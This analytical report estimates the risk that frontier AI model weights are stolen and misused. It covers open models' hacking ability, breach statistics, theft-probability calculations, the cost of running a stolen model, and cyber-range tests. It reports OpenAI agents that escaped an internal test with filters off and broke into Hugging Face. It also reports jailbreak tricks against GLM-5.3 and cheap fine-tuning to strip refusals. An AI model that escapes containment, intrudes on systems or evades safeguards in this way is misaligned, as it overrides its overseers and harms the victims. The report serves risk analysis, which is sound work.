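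If a study finds that an open model correctly explains how to grow a dangerous microbe, the result means little until people using the model are compared with people using a search engine. If the model group answers 60 per cent of the questions correctly and the search group 55, the model's marginal effect is 5 percentage points. Even that gain matters only if a lack of knowledge was holding people back. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that most had skipped some of these checks.

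In two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automatic searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could run the same searches, but considerable for non-consensual sexual images. The Oxford and IWF counts have since borne out the second judgement.

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, took a similar position. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government not to restrict them for now, but to collect evidence and be ready to act on it.

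Both documents' conclusions were reasonable for the models of their day, but the conclusion about hacking would hold only as long as open models added little to the tools hackers already had.

### GLM-5.3

By August 2026 this had changed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai considered its GLM-5.3 so capable of finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Z.ai had trained the model in these skills by letting it practise in controlled environments.

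A month after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete, working attacks by itself. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, while the same tricks failed against protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their comparison of safeguards is not neutral. The comparison also matters a little less here because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards altogether.

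The clearest evidence of what the model adds comes from an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The experiment used the "patch gap", the days between a developer publishing a fix in open code and the fix reaching users' computers. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the code changes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped, and up to 48 hours to use them. The model had to work out the flaw from each fix, write an exploit for it, and then get round the browser's other protections. In the newest versions, it got round them by also exploiting a second flaw that nobody had published.

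For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, GLM-5.3 produced a web page that copied a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and the computing cost about $1,000 per version. No company that supplied access to the model refused or interrupted the work. Mozilla has since fixed the second flaw.

Ament and colleagues meant to imitate an unskilled hacker with little money, but they spent over $100,000 in total on Firefox, mostly on building a realistic test environment and on early trials. An unskilled hacker would have neither the money nor the expertise for that, at least until somebody publishes the set-up. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no working attack. So the model made a rare skill much cheaper for people who were already fairly competent. This is a real marginal risk, but a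 smaller one than "$1,000 an exploit" implies.

### Whether the quiet is reassuring

In early autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that GLM-5.3 was in effect a test of the fears about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to Mythos in April because of its hacking ability. More than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, a comparable model, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April, with more incidents but no sudden jump in danger. After PHP2Shell and a run of other critical flaws emerged, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by the argument but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

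One weakness of his argument is that it relies on only two months of waiting. That is long enough for a worm like WannaCry to appear, and none has. But it is too short to rule out espionage, or a criminal who steals data now and uses it next year, as the Vastaamo hacker did.

Defenders also had a head start on GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had over four months to do this before GLM-5.3's weights came out, although owners had certainly not patched everything by then. If thieves had posted Mythos online in April, attackers and defenders would have started on the same day. The quiet after GLM-5.3 is partly a result of the defenders' head start, so it is weak evidence about what would follow a leak without one.

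Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a private AI agent that helps a little with every task could transform it. This would be hard to see in the news because it would look like ordinary crime at a higher rate. Saxe's argument fits poorly with the two hackers who could break in but not get paid, unless the agent is as useful for negotiating ransoms as for breaking in.

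### What defenders gain

Open weights also help people under attack. One example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the think tank ORF Middle East, the attackers were OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from an internal test with their safety filters switched off. Hugging Face first sent the log of the attack, which had more than 17,000 events, to leading hosted models for analysis. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

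Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, the open predecessor of GLM-5.3, on its own machines. The model reconstructed the timeline and listed the stolen credentials in hours instead of days, and none of the sensitive material left the company. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before they need it.

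ORF Middle East argues that most countries may have to build their defences on open models. Anthropic offered its most capable hacking model to roughly 150 approved organisations. Hugging Face was not one of them, and a hospital in Nairobi or a payments company in Jakarta is even less likely to be on such a list. Lawfare goes further and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle", which governments should give up in favour of securing their systems.

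AISI lists other benefits of open models, including privacy, stability and research that requires access to the weights, some of it done by AISI's own staff. Another benefit is lower price. One long simulated attack on AISI's test network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

These benefits are a reason to be cautious about applying the open-model record to theft. After a release, defenders have the same model as attackers, so the observed harm is what remains after both have used it. After a theft that stays secret, only the thief and the developer have the model, and a hospital or a browser maker may not be able to use it. A secretly stolen model could therefore do more harm per user than the same model would if anyone could download it.

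### How far behind open models are

The main limit on the test is that it has never included the best model of its time. AISI has tested hacking ability since 2023, and the most capable models have always been closed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the general gap by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach an open model's score on a common index. The best open model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had matched 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

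Open models fall a day further behind every day until somebody releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. On a different index, Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, so there is no sign that open models are about to catch up in general ability.

Open models are further behind in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap at six to seven months as of October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report index scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 165 for Mythos Preview from April, and 171 for the best closed models in October, but caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. GLM-5.3 scores somewhat below Mythos Preview, the model Fasano and colleagues compare it with.

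In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI used its own tests, so the two results do not show that the gap has widened since the summer. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model, open since November, had matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

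Even these gaps probably understate how far a stolen model could be ahead of open ones. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A thief inside a leading developer could take a model that has not been released. Misuse of open models shows what people do with abilities that were at the frontier some months ago and that defenders have had time to study.

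Publishers also take precautions before they release a model. Z.ai's two-week delay was one example, and Maier describes how Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. A thief would get the version from before these steps.

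## Estimating how likely a theft of frontier weights is

A thief who took an unreleased model could do more harm with it than with any model people can download today, so it matters how likely such a theft is. No frontier developer has disclosed one. Forecasters can start with the rate of ordinary data breaches at other firms and adjust it, or they can infer a rate from the lack of known thefts. Both estimates depend heavily on choices that the data cannot settle.

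### How often large firms have a breach

Verizon's yearly count of breaches is widely quoted, but it does not give the chance that any one firm will have a breach. The 2026 count covers November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026) and includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, nearly double the previous year's 12,195 (SecurityWeek, *Verizon DBIR 2026*, 2026). Verizon collects its cases from many sources, so the count can double if those sources begin covering twice as many firms, even if each firm's risk stays the same.

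The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), by the American research firm Cyentia Institute, uses a database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents. It estimates that a typical organisation's chance of at least one significant incident in a year rose from 2.5 per cent in 2008 to 9.3 per cent in 2024. These incidents include ransomware and system failures as well as theft.

The 9.3 per cent figure is deliberately high. Nobody knows how many organisations exist in the world, so the researchers divide by the number in their own database, all of which have had an incident at some point. If 200 of 1,000 firms have ever had an incident and 18 have one this year, dividing by the 200 gives a rate of 9 per cent, while dividing by the 1,000 gives 1.8 per cent. The researchers justify their choice by arguing that firms prone to future incidents have probably had one already.

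Cyentia found that firms with yearly revenue above $100 billion were 3.46 times as likely as the median organisation to have an incident, which implies a chance of about 32 per cent a year. This estimate is rough, since multiplying the median rate in the same way gives 14 per cent for the information sector, which includes software companies, while Cyentia's latest direct estimate for that sector is 8.4 per cent. An older Cyentia analysis, reported by Claims Journal (2020), put the yearly chance of a breach at about one half for the 250 largest American firms.

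Insurers see far fewer cases than surveys find, because clients claim only for losses worth claiming. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that large clients of Chubb, a major insurer, made about 15 claims per 100 cyber policies in 2024 and roughly 10 in 2025. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the British government's technology department (DSIT), 69 per cent of large businesses said they had noticed a breach or attack in the past year.

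| Source | What it counts | Group | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | Any breach or attack the firm noticed | Large British businesses | 69% |
| DSIT | Cyber crimes, mostly phishing | Large British businesses | 48% |
| Claims Journal | Breaches | 250 largest American firms | About 50% |
| Cyentia Institute | Significant, publicly known incidents | Firms with revenue above $100 billion | About 32% |
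| Insurance Journal | Insurance claims | Chubb's large clients, 2025 | About 10 per 100 policies |

The highest figure is about seven times the lowest, mainly because each source counts something different. Most of the British cases are phishing, meaning deceptive messages that try to obtain a password or a payment. Only 3 per cent of all British businesses suffered a cyber crime other than phishing, and the median cost of a firm's most disruptive breach or attack was £0. The survey also misses intrusions that firms didn't notice.

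None of these rates measures how often a thief copies a firm's most closely guarded file, which must be much rarer than breaches in general.

### Why the average breach is a poor guide

The median incident in Cyentia's data cost about $603,000, but the average was $14 million, about 23 times as much, because a few losses were very large. The average therefore describes neither a typical incident nor the worst ones.

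The number of records per breach is even more uneven. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found that large breaches follow a power law:

**chance that a breach exposes at least V records ∝ 1 ÷ V^0.7**

Under this rule, a breach ten times as large is about five times as rare, because 10^0.7 is about 5. For every 500 breaches of around 10,000 records (5 million in total), there would be 100 of around 100,000 (10 million) and 20 of around a million (20 million). Each step up in size doubles the total number of records, so the average breach size keeps growing as long as larger breaches are possible. Twice as many breaches would expose about 2.7 times as many records.

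*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) examined 8,574 breaches from 2007 to early 2015. About 7 per cent of them (619) exposed more than 50,000 records each, and these accounted for about 99 per cent of all the records exposed. A breach cannot expose more records than the victim holds, and the paper estimated a ceiling of about 200 million records per breach, which was rising over time.

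With a ceiling on breach size, the average is finite but still misleading. In one version of their model, the average breach above 50,000 records exposes 3.1 million. The median is only about 208,000, and just one such breach in eight is larger than the average. In a sample of four, there is a 59 per cent chance that none is above the average.

Researchers disagree about the shape of the distribution of breach sizes and about whether breaches are getting worse. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes form a bell curve, to 2,253 American breaches. They conceded that the biggest breaches did not fit the curve well. A log-normal distribution has a finite average even without a ceiling on size, although rare cases still have a large effect on that average. Edwards and his colleagues found no trend in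 size or frequency over ten years, and concluded that a few very large breaches had produced the apparent rise in the yearly averages. Wheatley and his co-authors also found that the frequency of large breaches was roughly stable, but that their sizes were increasing.

Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, looked separately at breaches by outside hackers and found them growing in number and size. Edwards and colleagues had found no trend in malicious breaches, but their data ended in September 2015 and they counted insider breaches and card fraud as malicious. The later result is therefore the better guide to hacking.

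Even a good model of such data gives wide forecasts. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette predicted that hackers would expose about 500 million American records in the second half of 2018, with a 5 per cent chance of more than 7 billion. The real total was close to 500 million. Financial losses probably vary less between breaches than record counts do. Their paper cites an estimate that cost rises with breach size to the power of 0.76, so a breach ten times as large costs about six times as much.

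State-linked hackers account for a large share of the losses from the worst incidents. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest incidents that spread to several organisations, and linked states to one in five of the incidents but 58 per cent of the recorded losses. The 2020 *Information Risk Insights Study* covers 103 extreme events from 2015 to 2019, with total losses of $18 billion, of which NotPetya alone caused nearly a fifth.

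If harm from stolen AI models is similarly uneven, we should expect the first few leaks to do little damage. We should expect the same if weight theft is generally harmless, so the early cases can't show which is true. Multiplying a rate of theft by the average harm so far would leave out the rare, very harmful cases that, if they exist, make up most of the risk.

### How the comparison group changes the answer

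A reference class is the group of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new one. Cyentia's study shows how much the choice of class can matter. The median loss was $950,000 among 2024 incidents in its main database, which serves mainly insurers, and $28.5 million among 2024 incidents that a threat-monitoring company found largely through news coverage.

Three hypothetical calculations show the same effect for weights. Each gives the yearly chance that a thief copies the weights of at least one of five frontier developers.

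- **Ordinary technology firms.** Cyentia's rate for the information sector is 8.4 per cent a year. Suppose one incident in 50 reaches the victim's best-guarded asset. The chance for each developer is 0.084 × 0.02, or about 0.17 per cent, which makes about 0.8 per cent for all five.
- **Giant corporations.** With the same assumption and a rate of 32 per cent, the chance is about 3 per cent.
- **Targets of top state agencies.** Suppose each developer faces one determined attempt a year and one attempt in five succeeds. The chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

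The last group has the weakest data. RAND lists organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security, including American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. These cases show that well-defended targets can be breached, but outsiders can't calculate a success rate from them because they have no list of failed attempts.

RAND grades attacks, rather than targets, in five categories of increasing "operational capacity". OC1 is an amateur with a budget of up to about $1,000, and OC2 is a lone professional looking for easy opportunities. OC3 covers criminal gangs and insiders, with budgets of up to about $1 million, and OC4 covers the routine operations of leading state agencies. OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

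RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each would be for each category of attacker against an average technology company with standard security. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. So a company that has kept out every criminal may still have no defence against some of the methods a state could use.

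The experts mostly agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, the attackers who matter most. They agreed that insiders are a serious danger. Each score is for a single operation. If an attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and ten groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

No single comparison group fits a frontier developer well, because most criminals probably treat it like other technology firms, while a few state agencies may treat it like a weapons laboratory. It makes more sense to estimate the risk from each kind of attacker separately and then combine the results. On the figures above, the combined risk depends almost entirely on how often states try and how often they succeed, and both of those inputs are invented.

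The large size of weight files makes copying easier to spot, but this gives the defender limited protection. Developers routinely move large files between their own machines, so size alone does not make a transfer suspicious. They also make smaller, quantised versions of their models. Some staff have permission to handle the files, and an alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it before the copy is complete.

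### Intrusions that are not known to have reached weights

Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette recommend the nuclear safety practice of studying near misses, which a count of accidents leaves out. AI companies have had several intrusions and at least one alleged insider case in which, as far as outsiders know, nobody took frontier weights.

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where staff discussed the design of the company's technology. According to *The New York Times*, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because they thought the hacker was a private individual without links to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach in July 2024, when the newspaper reported it.

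In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face, they used a malicious dataset to run their code on a machine that processed it, then collected credentials and moved through several internal groups of computers over a weekend. When the company published its account, it had not finished checking whether the agents had reached customer or partner data. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. Statistics on breaches by criminals and spies don't include attacks like this one.

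There were two cases at frontier developers in October 2026. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's systems through other companies' software. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which draws on *The Washington Post*, the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic said that its weights, source code and users' conversations were safe, that it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

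The other case involves an alleged insider. On 9 October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November.

Nobody in these cases is known to have tried to break through the protections around frontier weights, so the cases provide little evidence of how strong those protections are. They do show that outsiders and staff can get inside such companies by other routes. Suppliers are a common route. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that outside parties such as suppliers played a part in 48 per cent of breaches, up from about 30 per cent the year before.

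The cases also show how incomplete the public record is. Outsiders learned about the intrusion into the OpenAI forum from a newspaper, and about the one into Anthropic's business systems from the intruder's own report, which someone trying to stay hidden would not have published.

### An estimate from zero known thefts

A forecaster can also start from the lack of known thefts at frontier developers. All the inputs below are illustrative. Suppose five frontier developers have each operated for four years, a total of 20 developer-years, with no thefts. This uses the narrow definition of theft, which excludes leaks by people the developer had trusted with a copy.

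Twenty developer-years without a theft do not show that theft is impossible, even though dividing thefts by time gives a rate of zero (0 ÷ 20). If the true rate were one theft per 100 developer-years, the most likely number of thefts in 20 developer-years would still be zero.

Statisticians deal with this by starting from a prior, a spread of possible rates that they consider before looking at the record. The Jeffreys prior, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, is a standard choice for someone who wants the prior to affect the result as little as possible. For a rate of events, it has the same effect as adding half an event to the count:

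**mean rate = (0 + 0.5) ÷ 20 = 0.025 thefts a year per developer**

That is one theft every 40 years for each developer. Next year, the five developers will add five developer-years. At a rate *r*, the chance that none of them suffers a theft is e^(−5r), provided thefts happen independently and at a steady rate. Nobody knows *r*, so the calculation averages this chance over all possible rates and gives more weight to those that fit the record best. The average turns out to be a square root:

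**chance of at least one theft next year = 1 − √(20 ÷ 25) ≈ 11 per cent**

Multiplying 0.025 by five gives a slightly higher figure, 0.125, which is the expected number of thefts. The chance of at least one theft is lower because some of the possible rates are high enough to produce several thefts in one year.

The "rule of three" gives a rough upper limit on the rate. At a rate of *r* thefts per developer-year, the chance of 20 developer-years without a theft is e^(−20r). This falls to 5 per cent when 20*r* is about 3, so a clean record would be unlikely at any rate above 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15. A rate of 0.15 would mean a 53 per cent chance of at least one theft across the developers next year. The record is therefore too short to rule out a better-than-even chance of a theft next year.

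So far the calculation has assumed that every theft becomes public. Suppose only one in four does. Twenty developer-years in which a quarter of thefts would have come to light provide as much evidence as five developer-years of perfect information. The mean rate becomes 0.5 ÷ 5, or 0.1, and the chance of at least one theft next year becomes

**1 − √(5 ÷ 10) ≈ 29 per cent**

most of which is the chance of a theft that nobody hears about. The upper limit rises to 0.6 thefts a year per developer, which rules out very little. The same assumptions also give a one-in-two chance that at least one theft has already happened in secret.

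Any figure for the share of thefts that become public is a guess. Edwards and colleagues mention informal surveys in which security professionals estimated that between 60 and 89 per cent of incidents go unreported, but they warn that nobody can confirm these figures. If one in four thefts becomes public, 75 per cent go unreported, which is within that range. Thefts by states are probably much less likely to become public. Several national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they know of.

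| Assumptions | Chance of at least one theft next year |
|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior, no thefts, every theft becomes public | 11% |
| Same, but the prior treats all rates as equally likely | 20% |
| Same as the first row, but the LLaMA leak counts as one theft | 28% |
| Same as the first row, but one theft in four becomes public | 29% |
| Same as the first row, but one theft in ten becomes public | 47% |

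The second row uses the same evidence as the first but a different prior, one that many people would find just as reasonable. The estimate nearly doubles, which shows how little information 20 developer-years contain.

The intrusions at frontier developers offer a rough cross-check. OpenAI's forum, Anthropic's business systems and the OpenAI engineer make three cases in 20 developer-years, or 0.15 a year per developer. None is known to have involved weights. The Jeffreys prior adds half a case to each side, which makes the estimated share involving weights 0.5 ÷ 4, or 12.5 per cent. Multiplying the rate by this share gives 0.019 thefts a year per developer, or about a 9 per cent chance of at least one theft next year across all five. This is close to the earlier estimate of 11 per cent but does not independently confirm it, because both estimates come mostly from the half-case that the prior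 adds. The count of three is also uncertain, because it includes a researcher's test and an unproven accusation and omits all undisclosed intrusions.

The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Edwards and colleagues found that breaches cluster more than independent events at a steady rate would, possibly because different organisations face different rates. Frontier developers share some suppliers and probably attract the same state agencies. If one attacker found a method that worked on several developers, thefts would cluster. For the same average rate, clustering makes both a year with no theft and a year with several thefts more likely.

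### What past rates cannot capture

The past rate of theft is a good guide only if conditions stay similar, and at least three things are changing. One is that models are becoming more valuable to steal. In 2022 a stolen language model might have saved a competitor some research. A stolen frontier model could now find flaws in software or help with AI research, so more attackers have reason to want one and to spend more to get it. A developer may become worth a state's effort after three years in which it was not.

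Defences are improving as well. Chubb reports that claims from firms with more than $1 billion in revenue became about 68 per cent less frequent between 2020 and 2025, although the average cost of a claim roughly doubled in 2025. Cyentia's 2025 study also found that the chance of an incident had fallen for the largest firms since 2008, though it gives the fall as a third in one place and a half in another. Cyentia suggests that larger security budgets may be part of the explanation but says its data cannot show why the chance fell. If larger budgets did help, AI developers have plenty of money to reduce their own risk in the same way.

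Such changes can have a large effect on the estimate. If the danger to each developer has doubled every year and will double again next year, the 11 per cent becomes about 30 per cent. The early years without thefts are then weak evidence about the present, because thefts would have been unlikely in those years anyway. If the danger has halved every year instead, which is also consistent with the record of zero thefts, the figure is under 2 per cent.

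Hacking done by AI is the change that breach statistics cover least. Cathedral's agents needed less than 12 hours to get into Anthropic's business systems, and the attackers at Hugging Face carried out thousands of actions over a weekend. Verizon reports that AI has shortened the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from months to hours. Attacks that take less work will be attempted more often. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 40 per cent with ten attempts and 92 per cent with 50. Real attempts on one company are not independent, since a strong defence that stops the first will probably stop many of the others. Still, a small criminal group may become able to do work that once needed a team of specialists, which would blur RAND's categories and make much of the older data on weak attackers out of date.

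Defenders have the same tools. Hugging Face first noticed its intruders with the help of a language model that sorted security alerts. It is unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and the answer may differ between companies.

Waiting for more evidence would not narrow the estimate quickly. In the simplest calculation, another year without a theft would lower it from 11 per cent to about 9 per cent, while one confirmed theft would raise it to about 24 per cent. Frontier models go out of date within a year or so, and the methods for stealing them are changing at least as fast.

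## How harm from stolen weights would differ from harm from stolen records

The harm from a theft depends on whether anyone uses the stolen material, how many times, how much damage each use does and how much of that damage the victim can undo. For stolen records, researchers have at least rough figures for all four factors. For frontier weights, they have hardware prices, laboratory tests and a few months of experience with strong open models. This evidence suggests that the two kinds of theft differ on all four factors, though not always in a way that makes stolen weights more dangerous.

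### What it takes to run a stolen model

Anyone with an internet connection can try a stolen card number, but to use stolen weights, a thief needs the architecture and computing power that RAND lists, as well as people who can get the model working.

No frontier developer publishes the size of its models, so the best guide to the hardware needed to run them is Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the largest open models. Most of its 2.8 trillion weights are in 896 groups called experts, and the model uses only 16 of them for any one token. This reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may use a different 16. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a popular free program for running language models, explains that K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. It needs at least 16 of the smaller B200 chips.

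Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run K3, according to the cloud company Northflank (2026). In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, the Chinese writer 快刀青衣 (2026) puts the price of 64 chips at just over 17 million yuan, about $2.4 million. The writer compares the free weights to a famous restaurant's published recipe that calls for a kitchen with 64 stoves. The chips would draw about 45 kilowatts, so running them for a year would use about $40,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nearly all the cost is therefore the hardware.

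A thief can rent instead. *Kimi K3*, a page from the rental company Vast.ai, offers eight-chip servers on demand, with ready-made set-ups for this model. Suppose, for a rough estimate, that each chip rents for $5 an hour. Two servers then cost $80 an hour, or about $58,000 a month. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set-up guide, includes a configuration in which 16 chips made by AMD handle 48 requests at once. If a stolen model were about the size of K3, the costs might look like this:

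| | Criminal group | State agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 48 AI agents at once, for a month | 1,000 AI agents at once, for as long as the chips last |
| Chips | 16, rented | 336, bought |
| Cost of the chips | About $58,000 | About $13 million |
| Share of the largest budget in RAND's category | 6% of $1 million | 1.3% of $1 billion |

These figures are rough because the rental price is a guess, closed models may be larger than K3, and the table leaves out staff. But even at three times that rental price, the criminals would pay about $173,000 a month, which a gang like Akira, with its $244 million in ransoms, could easily afford.

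The cost of the skill needed to run a stolen model is harder to estimate. K3 starts with one command only because other people had already done the difficult part. It stores long texts in memory in an unusual way, and vLLM's engineers could redesign part of their program to handle this because Moonshot had shared the design. Nobody would publish such software for a secret model, so a thief would have to steal the developer's own code too, or write a replacement. vLLM's set-up guide specifies versions of drivers and network settings, and it warns that two settings for AMD chips can conflict and "corrupt output without an error". A team that made this mistake with a stolen model might think that the file was damaged. Avoiding it takes tacit knowledge, as keeping fingerprints off a centrifuge rotor did.

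This would probably delay a competent thief by weeks rather than years. An intruder who can copy terabytes of weights can often copy the code too, since it is far smaller, and a good coding model could help write any missing parts. Outsiders also learn quickly. After Moonshot released the code for one part of K3, an independent programmer made it faster on older chips, and vLLM's engineers adapted the improvement to newer ones within a day.

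Some thieves would also need to fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sets stricter limits on accounts it considers risky and watches them more closely, but a thief running a stolen copy would face only the refusals. Removing them cost less than $200 for the largest Llama 2 and would cost more for a model 40 times that size, partly because fine-tuning usually starts from more precise weights. For Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is as large as K3, the more precise weights take up 5.6 terabytes instead of 1.4, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A thief might avoid this fine-tuning by stealing a different version, since developers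 keep copies from before the refusal training and OpenAI has a more permissive version of its latest model for approved security professionals.

Models are getting cheaper to run, but a thief would get only part of the saving. Much of it comes with new models, and the thief has only the old one. Moonshot, for example, charges a third less for K3.1 Pro than for K3, as Maier notes. Better chips and software would still help the thief. vLLM's engineers trained a small model to guess several of K3's next tokens, which K3 then checks in a single pass. This raised the speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. A thief would have to train a similar small model to work with the stolen one.

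The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and later rules have both tightened and eased the restrictions. These controls are unlikely to keep a Chinese agency from running a copy of a stolen model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, built K3 and sells access to it despite the controls, and vLLM's guide links to a version for Ascend chips, made by the Chinese firm Huawei. But an agency that wants thousands of copies has to take chips away from other work, so the controls limit the scale of misuse more than they prevent it. They do little to stop a criminal group in another country that rents 16 chips under a false name.

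Amateurs and small-time fraudsters account for much of the misuse of stolen records, but most would lack the hardware and skill to run a stolen model. They could still use one if a capable thief sold access to it. Criminals already trade illicit access to hosted models, and the developer could not cut off a seller who had a copy of the weights.

### One use: the Zero Energy test

Misuse of a stolen identity costs the victim a few hundred dollars on average. The damage from one use of a stolen model depends on what the model can do by itself. The best public evidence on this is a test that AISI published on 1 December 2026.

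The AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and gives an AI model the task of breaking in. Its newest range, Zero Energy, which it designed with the security firm SpecterOps, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

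GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

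AISI ran the models without the public product's safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. This makes the test more relevant to weight theft, because a thief would remove the safeguards too.

The test has other limits that do matter here. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to detect and respond to intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started with a foothold in the network. The 12 successes make it unlikely that the model's success rate on Zero Energy is below about 78 per cent, since at that rate it would succeed 12 times in a row only one time in 20. But they are much weaker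 evidence about any other network.

The security company Irregular separately tested how well models avoid detection, a skill that the missing defenders would have challenged. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51, so the skill had barely improved between GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra, which solved it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular did not run the detection tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI regards its own result as "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models might do better with different prompting or more time.

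The low cost matters even if real networks are much harder to break into. If only one attempt in 100 succeeded against real companies, at $168 per attempt, a successful break-in would cost $16,800 in computing, which is well within a gang's budget. The victim's loss depends on what the intruder does next. The firms that NotPetya hit lost hundreds of millions of dollars each, while the owners of the 22 firewalls where the PHP attackers left only a backdoor may not have noticed any loss.

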